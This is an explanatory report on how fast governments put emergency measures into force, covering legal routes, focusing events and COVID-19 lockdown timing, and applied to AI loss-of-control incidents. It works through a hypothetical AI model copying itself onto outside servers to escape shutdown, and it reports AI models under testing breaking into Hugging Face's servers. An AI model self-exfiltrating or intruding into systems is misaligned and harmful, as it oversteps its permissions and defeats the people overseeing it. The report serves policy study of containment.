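# How fast governments can act in an emergency, and which powers could be used that fast against an AI crisis

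## How a government's reaction time is measured

Governments usually act slowly. A bill needs a majority and a regulation has to go through public comment, and either can take months or years. In emergencies, though, governments have sometimes acted within hours. The United States closed its airspace on the morning of 11 September 2001. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic took its two newest models offline the same day it received a government directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

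Reaction time matters for AI because some failures might leave governments very little time to act. Researchers call it loss of control when people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some of these incidents could unfold faster than human decision cycles. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that containment may fail if a system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the risk. We can only guess how fast a catastrophic incident would unfold, but we can measure how fast governments put measures into force, because emergencies leave dated documents behind. If a runaway system needed two days to spread beyond reach, and no government had ever put a comparable measure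 into force in under a week, planners would know not to count on an improvised response.

### Four stages

Reaction time is the time from the first available sign of a danger to the moment a government measure takes effect on it. It has four stages. Detection lasts from the first sign until the responsible officials know about the danger. Decision lasts from then until they choose to act, and it includes whatever time they spend doubting the news. Authorization is the time they need to obtain the legal power for the measure, and implementation the time it takes to carry the measure out. The total is the sum:

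T = T_detection + T_decision + T_authorization + T_implementation

Adding up the stage times gives the exact total only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. If lawyers draft an order while ministers are still arguing about it, the sum counts those hours twice and is too high.

*A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (Friedman, 1948) divides the delay in a government's response to an economic disturbance into three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. Friedman wanted to replace case-by-case economic management with automatic rules, such as taxes that bring in less when incomes fall, partly because an automatic reaction has no recognition lag. The recognition lag could be negative if forecasts were good enough for a government to act before the need arose, but Friedman advised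 against relying on this, given forecasters' record.

Disaster researchers divide public warnings into similar stages. Sorensen (2015) models the time officials take to decide on a warning, the time the warning takes to spread, and the time people take to start protecting themselves. For AI incidents, Gruetzemacher uses the stages of detection, verification, response and recovery, which follow the usual cycle for handling computer security incidents.

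None of these schemes separately measures the time it takes to obtain legal authority. Friedman's would count it as part of the lag between recognition and action. This report treats it as a separate stage because delays there need a different remedy. Better monitoring shortens detection, but only a legislature, acting in advance, can enact a missing power.

The best evidence that the stages behave differently comes from public health. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, timed 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target allows seven days to detect a threat, one day to notify the health authorities and seven more to complete a set of early response actions. The median event took six days to detect and eight days to respond to, with notification on the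 day of detection. Which stage was slow depended on the type of threat, and a health ministry that measured only the total time would miss this. Diseases carried by insects and other vectors took a median of 38 days to detect and four to respond to, while foodborne and waterborne outbreaks took one day to detect and 17 to respond to.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose an AI model begins copying itself onto outside servers and the government eventually orders a shutdown. The government's measured reaction time depends heavily on which moment is chosen as the starting point.

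| Time | Event | Hours since first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 00:00 | A company's logs record the first copy | 0 |
| Monday 18:00 | The company tells the responsible officials | 18 |
| Tuesday 04:00 | The officials accept that the danger is real | 28 |
| Tuesday 06:00 | They choose to order a shutdown | 30 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The lawyers finish the order and a minister signs it | 33 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The last of the servers stops running the model | 38 |

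Detection took 18 hours, decision 12, authorization three and implementation five, so T = 18 + 12 + 3 + 5 = 38 hours. A press office could fairly claim that the government acted within ten hours of accepting that there was a danger, but only the 38-hour figure shows whether the response was fast enough, because the model was spreading the whole time. If the model needed 24 hours to get out of reach, the response came 14 hours too late. Overlapping the stages would have saved time. If the lawyers had done their three hours of drafting while the officials were still deliberating, the servers would have stopped at 11:00, after 35 hours, although the four stages would still add up to 38.

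In real cases, the first sign is harder to date. For a disease that is new to an area, Bochner and colleagues start the clock on the day the first patient fell ill. For a disease that is always present, they start it on the day cases rose by a set amount above the usual level. Investigators usually establish these dates afterwards by tracing an outbreak backwards, which is a little unfair to the officials involved, because a sign can be available without anyone being able to tell it from noise. Sorensen starts the clock later, when someone notifies the warning officials of a threat. That is sensible for judging a warning office, but it leaves out detection, so it is the wrong starting point for judging whether a danger could develop faster than the state can respond.

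The end point needs to be defined as carefully as the start. In the 41 health events, the authorities typically took their first response action on the day of notification, and in 33 of them they did so within a day. Finishing all the early actions took a median of eight days. The same governments therefore look fast or slow depending on whether one times the first action or the last. For AI, Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident from growing, from threat neutralization, which removes the system for good and could take much longer if the system has left dormant copies on other machines. Reaction time, as defined here, ends with containment, so an order that nobody has yet carried out does not count as the end point.

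### Three legal routes

How long authorization takes depends mostly on which legal route is available. The quickest is standing authority, a power an official can already use under existing law. Authorization may then take no longer than drafting and signing an order. Other powers can be used only after somebody declares an emergency or finds that one exists, which adds a step, though often a short one. Where neither kind of power exists, the legislature has to pass a new statute.

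*National Emergency Powers* (2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, describes how the government used both a proclamation and a statute to close American banks within a single week in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed a national "bank holiday" on 6 March, some 48 hours after taking office, relying on a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies. The report calls that authority "somewhat questionable". On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which gave the closure firm legal support. Three days is extremely fast for a statute, but the banks were already closed by then. Abraham Lincoln had gone further in the spring of 1861, when he blockaded southern ports and enlarged the army and navy while Congress was out of session, trusting that it would ratify his decisions later. It did ratify the military expansion.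 A leader who is willing to act on weak authority can therefore cut the authorization stage to almost nothing, but a court, or the people who have to carry out the order, may not accept it.

Most American emergency declarations now fall under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four proclaimed emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933, and 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency. Under the Act, the president must formally declare an emergency and name the powers being activated. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature, but the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983. Congress now needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency against the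 president's wishes. Nearly 100 statutory provisions require only the declaration itself, as Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another*, a critique of how presidents use them.

The National Emergencies Act allows a fast reaction because its checks come after a declaration is already in force. Renewal is due after a year, and any vote in Congress or lawsuit also follows the declaration. Courts do strike down emergency measures, as the Supreme Court did with President Trump's global tariffs in February 2026, but usually after the measure has had its effect. Some new measures also don't need a new declaration. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by a legal policy institute in New York, had 91 numbered entries by late June 2026, many of them recording later orders that widened an existing emergency. The oldest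 emergency, which concerns Iranian government property, was declared in November 1979 and last renewed in November 2025, so an emergency in the legal sense need not be sudden or short.

The fastest measures may not rely on the Act. President George W. Bush did not declare an emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 until 14 September, so everything the government did on the first day, including closing the airspace, had to rely on some other power.

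New statutes usually take far longer to pass than the 1933 statute did. For example, Senator Frank Church introduced the first version of the National Emergencies Act in August 1974, and President Gerald Ford signed the Act in September 1976.

### Stopping things and making things

Implementation time depends more on what the government is trying to do. A prohibition stops an activity, as when a government grounds aircraft, freezes assets or orders a shutdown. A mobilization adds goods, staff or capacity, such as ventilators or vaccines. The bank holiday was a prohibition, so banks could comply by keeping their doors shut, but manufacturers have to build ventilators before they can fill an order for them.

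Outbreak response is largely mobilization, and the delays that Bochner and colleagues recorded seem to reflect this. Health officials in the five countries named 56 obstacles to a quick response. Nine were difficulties finding the resources to begin work, and another seven were shortages of protective equipment or countermeasures. A declaration of emergency may release money for such things, but it does not make them immediately available.

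A prohibition can also require a mobilization. Ordering a developer to switch off a model on its own servers is a simple prohibition. But if copies have escaped, enforcing the same order may require the government to mobilize technicians and tools it does not have.

### What the fastest case can tell

The floor for a given kind of measure is the shortest reaction time on record, though the true minimum may be lower. For example, the fastest known asset freeze proves that a government can freeze assets that quickly, but a faster freeze may be possible, since the officials involved may have had no reason to hurry more.

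A typical response will be slower than the fastest on record, often much slower. Among the 41 health events, the quickest detection came on the day the threat emerged, the median after six days and the slowest after 157. The fastest times also come only from successes. Where a danger did its damage and no measure ever took effect, there is no reaction time to record, so the comparison leaves out the worst failures.

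How events are selected also affects the results, though not always in the expected direction. Officials in the five countries chose events to represent the risks they faced, where data existed, and 27% met the full 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered all 1,435 events in Thailand that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025, and half met the target. The share is higher in the complete count than in the selected one, perhaps because the complete count includes many small and familiar outbreaks. Neither figure would reliably predict how fast governments would respond to a danger no one has handled before.

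A floor should come from a single case timed from end to end. Whoever is quick at one stage may be slow at the next, so combining the fastest detection from one case with the fastest decision from another gives a response that nobody has ever carried out. In the data on vaccine-preventable diseases, for example, the best times for the separate stages were one day to detect, zero to notify and four to respond, which add up to five days. But none of the ten outbreaks in that group met all three targets.

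A floor for one kind of measure also doesn't carry over to another. An asset freeze works through banks that already have compliance departments and lists of names to check, so its speed is little guide to how soon a government could find and stop copies of an AI model on machines in several countries. Even between similar measures, a floor is more reliable for showing that a response would be too slow than for showing that it would be fast enough. If a crisis would be over in less time than the relevant floor, no response on record would have been quick enough to stop it. A government facing a slower crisis might act in time, but only if it notices early and already has the power it needs.

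## How officials come to accept that an emergency exists

In many emergencies, most of the reaction time passes before anyone considers a particular measure, as happened in the outbreaks of vector-borne disease that Bochner and colleagues timed. Better surveillance would remove some of that delay, but officials can also have good evidence of a danger and not believe it. In 1940 the Dutch had plenty of intelligence about a coming German invasion, but Germany had respected their neutrality in the First World War, and the attack still came as a shock.

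Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), who give this example in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, attribute such failures to fairly ordinary causes: people struggle to recognize a threat they cannot imagine, many organizations are not designed to look for crises, and a warning that reaches one office may never reach the next. This kind of doubt is part of the decision stage, and sensors and reporting rules will not remove it.

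### Focusing events and policy windows

Officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, even when they believe a warning. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained how a problem gets their attention by describing three "streams" that run mostly independently: the problems people worry about, the solutions specialists work out, and the politics of what elected leaders are willing to do. Occasionally the three come together and open a "policy window", a short period in which a proposal that would normally stall can pass. People who have been promoting a solution for years try to use the window before it closes, which is why a bill that appears days after a disaster was often drafted before it.

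Such a window can open after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves a problem to the top of the government's agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, to include powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined it more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall on an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at practically the same time. This last condition matters most for reaction time, because officials who hear the news along with everyone else cannot spend weeks doubting it in private. Birkland calls an event that meets the definition a "potential" focusing event, since only later developments can show whether it focused attention.

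Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony before Congress to measure the attention they drew. The kind of disaster made a large difference. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska did damage that was visible on television, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock over federal oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and Birkland points out that nuclear politics was already highly polarized.

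A focusing event can make officials accept within hours that they have a problem, but legislation can take much longer because lawmakers still have to agree on what to do. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act almost 17 months later, in August 1990.

Organized interests can also keep a problem off the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the "policy monopolies" that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones identified, which are stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Those who lose out may try to change how people see the problem, or take it to another institution where they have a better chance.

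### Crises that creep

Some dangers build up without any event that forces attention. Boin and colleagues call these creeping crises. In their definition, a creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems, develops over time and across places, and is foreshadowed by smaller "precursor events". It receives varying amounts of attention, and authorities do too little about it. The threat and the attention can therefore grow at quite different speeds.

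A single death can persuade officials that an emergency exists when years of evidence have not. AIDS killed Americans for years before politicians would speak about it. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of the disease in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had warned for years about the growing violence of organized crime. The violence became a political priority after a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer representing a key witness, outside his home in Amsterdam in September 2019.

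A partial response can make a creeping crisis worse, because once officials have dealt with a symptom, attention moves elsewhere while the underlying threat keeps growing. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the threat. Risk managers handle dangers that everyone agrees on, and crisis teams handle emergencies that have already broken out, but a creeping crisis is neither. A politician who takes charge of it risks being blamed for having ignored it earlier, and may prefer to hope that it breaks out under a successor.

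The closure of United States airspace, one of the fastest responses on record, came during an attack that few people could dispute, so officials spent little time establishing that there was an emergency. They would probably take far longer to establish this for a danger that grows gradually, which would make the whole response slower even if every later step went equally fast.

### The cost of waiting for proof

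Officials who act on the first weak sign of an emergency will often be wrong, but waiting for strong evidence will often make them late. Suppose a government office receives 41 reports a year that an AI system may be out of control, and 40 are false alarms. Each unnecessary shutdown costs $10 million in lost business, while the real incident does $20 million of damage every hour until the office acts.

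Waiting brings better information. After six hours the office can dismiss 30 of the false reports, and after 24 hours it can dismiss 38. Suppose also that it never dismisses the real one. The yearly cost is then

C = F × c + t × d

where F is the number of false shutdowns, c the cost of each, t the hours of delay in the real incident and d the damage per hour.

| Rule | False shutdowns | Cost of false shutdowns | Damage during the delay | Total |
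|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 40 | $400 million | $0 | $400 million |
| Wait 6 hours | 10 | $100 million | $120 million | $220 million |
| Wait 24 hours | 2 | $20 million | $480 million | $500 million |

With these numbers, waiting six hours is the best of the three rules. Acting at once would be cheaper if the damage ran above $50 million an hour, and waiting the full day would be cheaper if it ran below about $4.4 million. But nobody knows the damage rate at the start of a new kind of crisis, and the damage may not grow steadily. If the system would be out of reach after four hours, both waiting rules would fail, no matter how many false alarms they avoided.

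Real emergencies are so rare in this example that even the best rule produces ten false shutdowns for every justified one. That ratio would be hard to defend before a legislature, and the table doesn't include the political damage. Boin and colleagues warn that a government can quickly lose the public's trust if it imposes drastic measures while the effects of a crisis are still uncertain. After a few false alarms, companies might also start to contest orders they would once have obeyed.

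Reducing the cost of a false shutdown would help more than asking officials to be braver. If the office could pause a system and restore it within the hour, so that a false shutdown cost $1 million, acting at once would cost $40 million a year, while waiting six hours would cost $130 million. Officials could then reasonably act on much weaker evidence, though a permanent shutdown would still call for more proof.

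### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The dates come mostly from the two companies.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face has shut them out | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, source unknown | 5 |
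| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring flags suspicious activity | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the breach | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source | 10 |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a bill | 12 |

Detection and attribution took up most of this time. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the company's detection to "earlier this week". Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the attack was over by Monday 13 July, so the company probably shut the models out soon after noticing them. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down. Finding out whose models they were took another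 seven days.

OpenAI was slower to notice. Its first public statement, on 21 July, correctly said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

An OpenAI team had noticed related activity in late May, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. The leaders handling that incident did not understand what the earlier activity meant. They fixed the faults they knew about, and testing resumed. This closely resembles the pattern in creeping crises, where treating a symptom takes attention away from the cause. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to recognize the danger, counting from late May, or eight days counting from the intrusion on 11 July.

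Private companies detected the breach and attributed it. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but Forlini could not establish when the FBI learned of it, and the bureau declined to comment. No government measure took effect in response to the breach, so there is no government reaction time to record. A government that wanted to order a shutdown on 16 July would not have known which company to send the order to. It would have had to wait until at least 20 July and would have depended on OpenAI to come forward.

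### Attention without a law

The breach met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and the public and most politicians learned on the same day that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the visible harm was small. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. In this respect the breach was more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez, because people had to imagine a more serious version. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a commentary from August, argues that little about the hack was new and asks why this one drew so much attention.

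The incident did lead to a bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of very powerful AI systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. Kingdon's theory would predict that the draft came first, and this may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. Its reporting rule excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, which is where this one began.

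The bill then stalled. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry could regulate itself. By then, new warnings from the industry had revived the debate, so the breach does not account for all the attention AI was getting.

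On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. The bill would have let companies control the kill switch themselves, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). In Kingdon's terms, the country had a recognized problem and several ready solutions, but political conditions did not yet favor action.

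California went further, though not especially fast. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that in the week of 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach and Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a plan that includes a power to shut down rogue AI agents. This move to a different institution fits Baumgartner and Jones's account. The lawsuit relies on existing law, while the shutdown power is still a recommendation.

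In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Kennedy doubted in September that any AI bill could pass in those last weeks. Lieu's prospects may improve in January, when he joins the leadership of a House with a Democratic majority.

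## How fast countries responded to COVID-19

During COVID-19, nearly every government faced the same virus within a few weeks, and researchers recorded what each one did, day by day. Comparing these responses helps show whether a response was slow because of the danger itself or because of the people handling it, which a single case such as the Hugging Face breach can't show.

### The Oxford tracker

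Much of the evidence on timing comes from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database that begins on 1 January 2020. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 400 people, most of them volunteers, searched press releases, official briefings and news reports from more than 180 countries. They coded what they found under 19 indicators, from school closures to income support. For most indicators, they dated a measure from the day it came into force, even if a minister had announced it earlier, which makes the data suitable for measuring reaction time.

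The tracker's best-known product is the stringency index, a daily score from 0 to 100 for how far a government restricted ordinary life. It averages nine indicators, which Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* lists: closures of schools, workplaces and public transport, cancelled public events, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home requirements, limits on internal movement, international travel controls and public information campaigns. Each indicator first gets its own score:

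I = 100 (v − 0.5(F − f)) / N

Here v is the level the coder recorded that day, and N is the highest level on that indicator's scale. F is 1 if the indicator has a flag for geographic reach and 0 if it doesn't. The flag, f, is 1 if the measure covers the whole country and 0 if it covers only part of it. If the government has no measure, the score is 0.

For public events, level 0 means no measure, level 1 means the government recommends cancelling them, and level 2 means it requires cancelling them. If a government bans public events in one region, then v = 2, N = 2, F = 1 and f = 0, so I = 100 (2 − 0.5)/2 = 75. Extending the ban to the whole country raises the score to 100, while a nationwide recommendation would score 50. Each indicator makes up a ninth of the index, so the regional ban adds 8.3 points to the country's total and the national ban adds 11.1.

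The formula treats every step on a scale as equally important, which Hale and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. They compared its scores with those from a statistical model that estimates the weights from the data, and the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (0.98).

### From the first case to a high level of restriction

*The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) covers 148 countries up to 1 May 2020. It counts the days from each country's first reported case until its score on the index passed 80. This threshold is demanding because a government that left two of the nine indicators at zero could score at most 77.8. The median was 20 days and the mean 26, and a quarter of the countries took 33 days or more.

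Grouping the countries by the date of their first measure gives an odd result:

| First measure of any kind | Countries | Median days from first case to index above 80 | Median days from first measure to index above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January | 6 | 48.5 | 92 |
| 13 January to 12 February | 74 | 25 | 57.5 |
| 12 February to 11 March | 45 | 17 | 22.5 |
| After 11 March | 23 | 9.5 | 13 |

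Countries that had their first case early appear to have responded the slowest, in large part because most countries responded at about the same time. Hale and colleagues found that most of 183 countries moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks around the middle of March, whatever the state of their own epidemics. If two countries both closed down on 20 March, and one had its first case on 20 January and the other on 10 March, their lags would be 60 days and ten days, a difference that does not measure how quickly either government could act.

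Countries that acted early also had less need for harsh measures. Singapore and Japan acted before 13 January and kept restrictions low or moderate for a long time. The United States and Sweden never reached the threshold of 80, so they have no lag to include in the averages.

Measuring response time from the first detected case is also misleading, because a country that tests few people finds its first case late and so appears to respond quickly. *Containing COVID-19* deals with both problems by recording how strict each country's restrictions were seven days after its first case and including only countries that had done more than 20,000 tests per million people.

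Governments mostly introduced their measures in a similar order, and economic support tended to come after closures. This fits the general rule that governments can prohibit activities faster than they can mobilize people and resources, though they also have less reason to pay people's wages before closing their workplaces.

### What made some governments faster

The clustering in March suggests governments copied each other. In most countries restrictions increased sharply before the tenth death, and in many before the tenth case. Hale and colleagues think governments may have been watching their neighbors or the world as a whole. Ma and colleagues give more weight to the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, because most countries outside the earliest group reached a high level of restrictions only after that date. The two explanations are hard to separate because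 Italy locked down the whole country that same week, and other European governments could see its hospitals filling up.

How quickly a government responded also depended heavily on where it was. *Trading Health for Wealth* compared China with the 37 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. These countries took an average of 31 days from 1 January to make any response. Differences between continents accounted for 74% of the variation in how long they took to reach their strictest level of response. These differences could reflect either the path of the virus or the example of neighbouring countries.

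The evidence that regime type affected the speed of response is weaker than public debate suggests. In a 2021 study included in the research review *COVID-19 and democracy*, Chen and colleagues examined how quickly the index rose in 152 countries. They found that neither democracy nor media freedom significantly predicted the speed of the response.

### What the index leaves out

The index measures official rules, not whether the police enforced them or people obeyed them. In spring 2020 Britain and France received the same score for their stay-at-home orders, although French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house and British residents did not. Where rules differ within a country, the index uses those of the strictest region, so a large federal country can look stricter than it was for most of its people.

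The index also doesn't measure voluntary behavior, such as people staying home because the news has frightened them, even though this slows an epidemic. The tracker records testing and contact tracing, but under separate health indicators that don't count towards stringency. A government that finds and isolates infected people early can therefore score lower than one that finds them late and has to lock down.

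### Four countries by date

Comparing dates avoids some of these problems. On 31 December 2019, the health authorities in Wuhan, China, publicly reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. This was the first sign of the disease that every government could see, although there had been earlier signs.

| Date | Government | Measure | Days since 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Taiwan | Starts health checks on passengers arriving from Wuhan | 0 |
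| 20 January | Taiwan | Activates its epidemic command center | 20 |
| 2 February | United States | Bars most foreign nationals who have recently been in China | 33 |
| 4 February | South Korea | Approves a commercial test under emergency rules | 35 |
| 23 February | South Korea | Raises its alert to the highest level | 54 |
| 13 March | United States | Declares a national emergency | 73 |
| 16 March | United Kingdom, United States | Advise the public to limit social contact | 76 |
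| 23 March | United Kingdom | Announces a lockdown | 83 |

Taiwan reacted on the day of the announcement, though with a modest measure that needed only some health officers at an airport. South Korea and the United States found their first cases within a day of each other, on 20 and 21 January. Two weeks later South Korea had approved a test that private companies could produce in bulk, while in the United States faulty government test kits held testing back for weeks. The United States acted quickly at the border, where its entry ban came two days before South Korea approved the test. None of the three countries issued a national stay-at-home order that spring, but most American states issued their own.

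Earlier epidemics are the usual explanation for how fast Taiwan and South Korea responded. Taiwan built its command system after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. South Korea changed its rules after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, so that its regulator could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Both therefore had standing authority to act, and people who knew how to use it, before COVID-19 appeared. But both are also close to China and had many travelers from there, and Japan, which had no SARS outbreak, was also among the earliest to act. Four countries are too few to tell whether experience with epidemics or closeness to China explains the early responses.

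The effect of state capacity is just as hard to isolate. South Korea's ability to produce tests clearly helped, but a reputation for capacity may do harm. The British health department gave misleading assurances about the country's readiness, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared as one reason decision-makers underestimated the threat.

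### What a week cost in England

The Inquiry, which the government set up to examine how the UK handled the pandemic, published its *Module 2 Report* on political decision-making in November 2025. Its chair, Hallett, summarized the response of the four governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a "lost month".

The UK was slow both to detect the spread of the virus and to act on it. It did too few tests to see how far the virus had spread, and it was clear only by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. Advice to keep apart followed on 16 March and the lockdown on 23 March. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a compulsory lockdown, although they all knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would be infected.

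Experience from the first wave did not reliably make the UK's governments faster. In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown at that point. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not impose a two-week "firebreak" lockdown until 23 October.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the first lockdown should have come a week earlier. Modeling showed that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction that Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, put at 48% (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

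The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled how the virus spread between age groups, care homes and hospitals, and fitted the model to records of deaths, tests, hospital admissions and antibody surveys. They then reran the model with the measures on different dates.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated first-wave deaths in England | 95% credible interval |
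|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In the model, locking down a week earlier prevents 23,000 deaths, while locking down a week later causes another 84,200. Infections were growing exponentially, so the first week of delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9 and the second by about 2.7. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have had a smaller effect, preventing about 8,300 deaths by 2 December.

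*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found a larger effect with a second model, which projected the observed growth in cases from an earlier start. Acting a week sooner would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Both models show fewer deaths from acting earlier, but their estimates differ by 11,000, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the method.

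### Objections to the estimate

The summary of the Inquiry's report said that modeling had "established" the number of deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this overstated the certainty of the result. The model's interval ran from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths prevented.

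The regulator also commented on what the model had compared. Neil Ferguson, one of the modelers, confirmed that the earlier scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated benefit of doing both a week sooner, and it can't be used to work out how much the compulsory order alone would have contributed.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the word "established" was too definitive but kept the finding. He pointed out that the main report used softer wording, that Hallett had relied on the evidence as a whole, and that witnesses broadly agreed the lockdown came a week late.

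Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, accusing the Inquiry of treating speculative modeling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) also complained that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths at all. The objection about causes has some merit, because Knock and colleagues let the rate of transmission change direction only on the dates of important policy changes. Their estimates may therefore attribute to government policy some of the effect of precautions that people took on their own. They also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had come earlier too.

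These objections weaken the number more than the case for acting quickly. If infections are doubling every few days, any measure that works will prevent more of them if it starts sooner. Comparisons between countries also support acting quickly, but the evidence is weaker. Ma and colleagues found that each day less between a country's first case and a high level of restriction was associated with new cases peaking 0.65 days earlier. But they measured the time to restrictions and the time to the peak from the same first case, so an early first case would lengthen both even if the restrictions had no effect.

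### A statute in six days

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Bill six days after its introduction, so it did not cause the delay. The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on Thursday 19 March, and it went through all its Commons stages the following Monday. The House of Lords took it up on Tuesday and finished on Wednesday 25 March, when it became law. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* counts four sitting days from introduction to law. The Welsh Assembly, whose consent the bill needed, gave it on the Tuesday.

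New Law Journal counted 102 sections and 29 schedules in the Coronavirus Act, which ran to 347 pages, so the drafting must have begun well before 19 March. Two House of Lords committees still reported on the bill. Both Houses passed it without a vote, according to PoliticsHome's *Emergency powers to tackle coronavirus spread become law*. Parliament used six of the 85 days between the news from Wuhan and the new Act. The American bank bill of 1933 became law even faster. In both countries, legislators acted within days because hardly any of them disputed that there was an emergency.

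Ministers imposed the lockdown with regulations under a public health law from 1984, not the Coronavirus Act. The regulations took effect in England on 26 March, three days after the lockdown was announced. Much of the Coronavirus Act dealt with other matters, such as staff shortages and the administrative load on public services. Hallett found that using existing health law allowed ministers to act quickly, but that it also fragmented decision-making, reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. The rules were often too complicated for the police to enforce. Ministers chose not to use Britain's general emergency statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Inquiry has recommended a review of whether that statute would suit future emergencies.

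## The closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001

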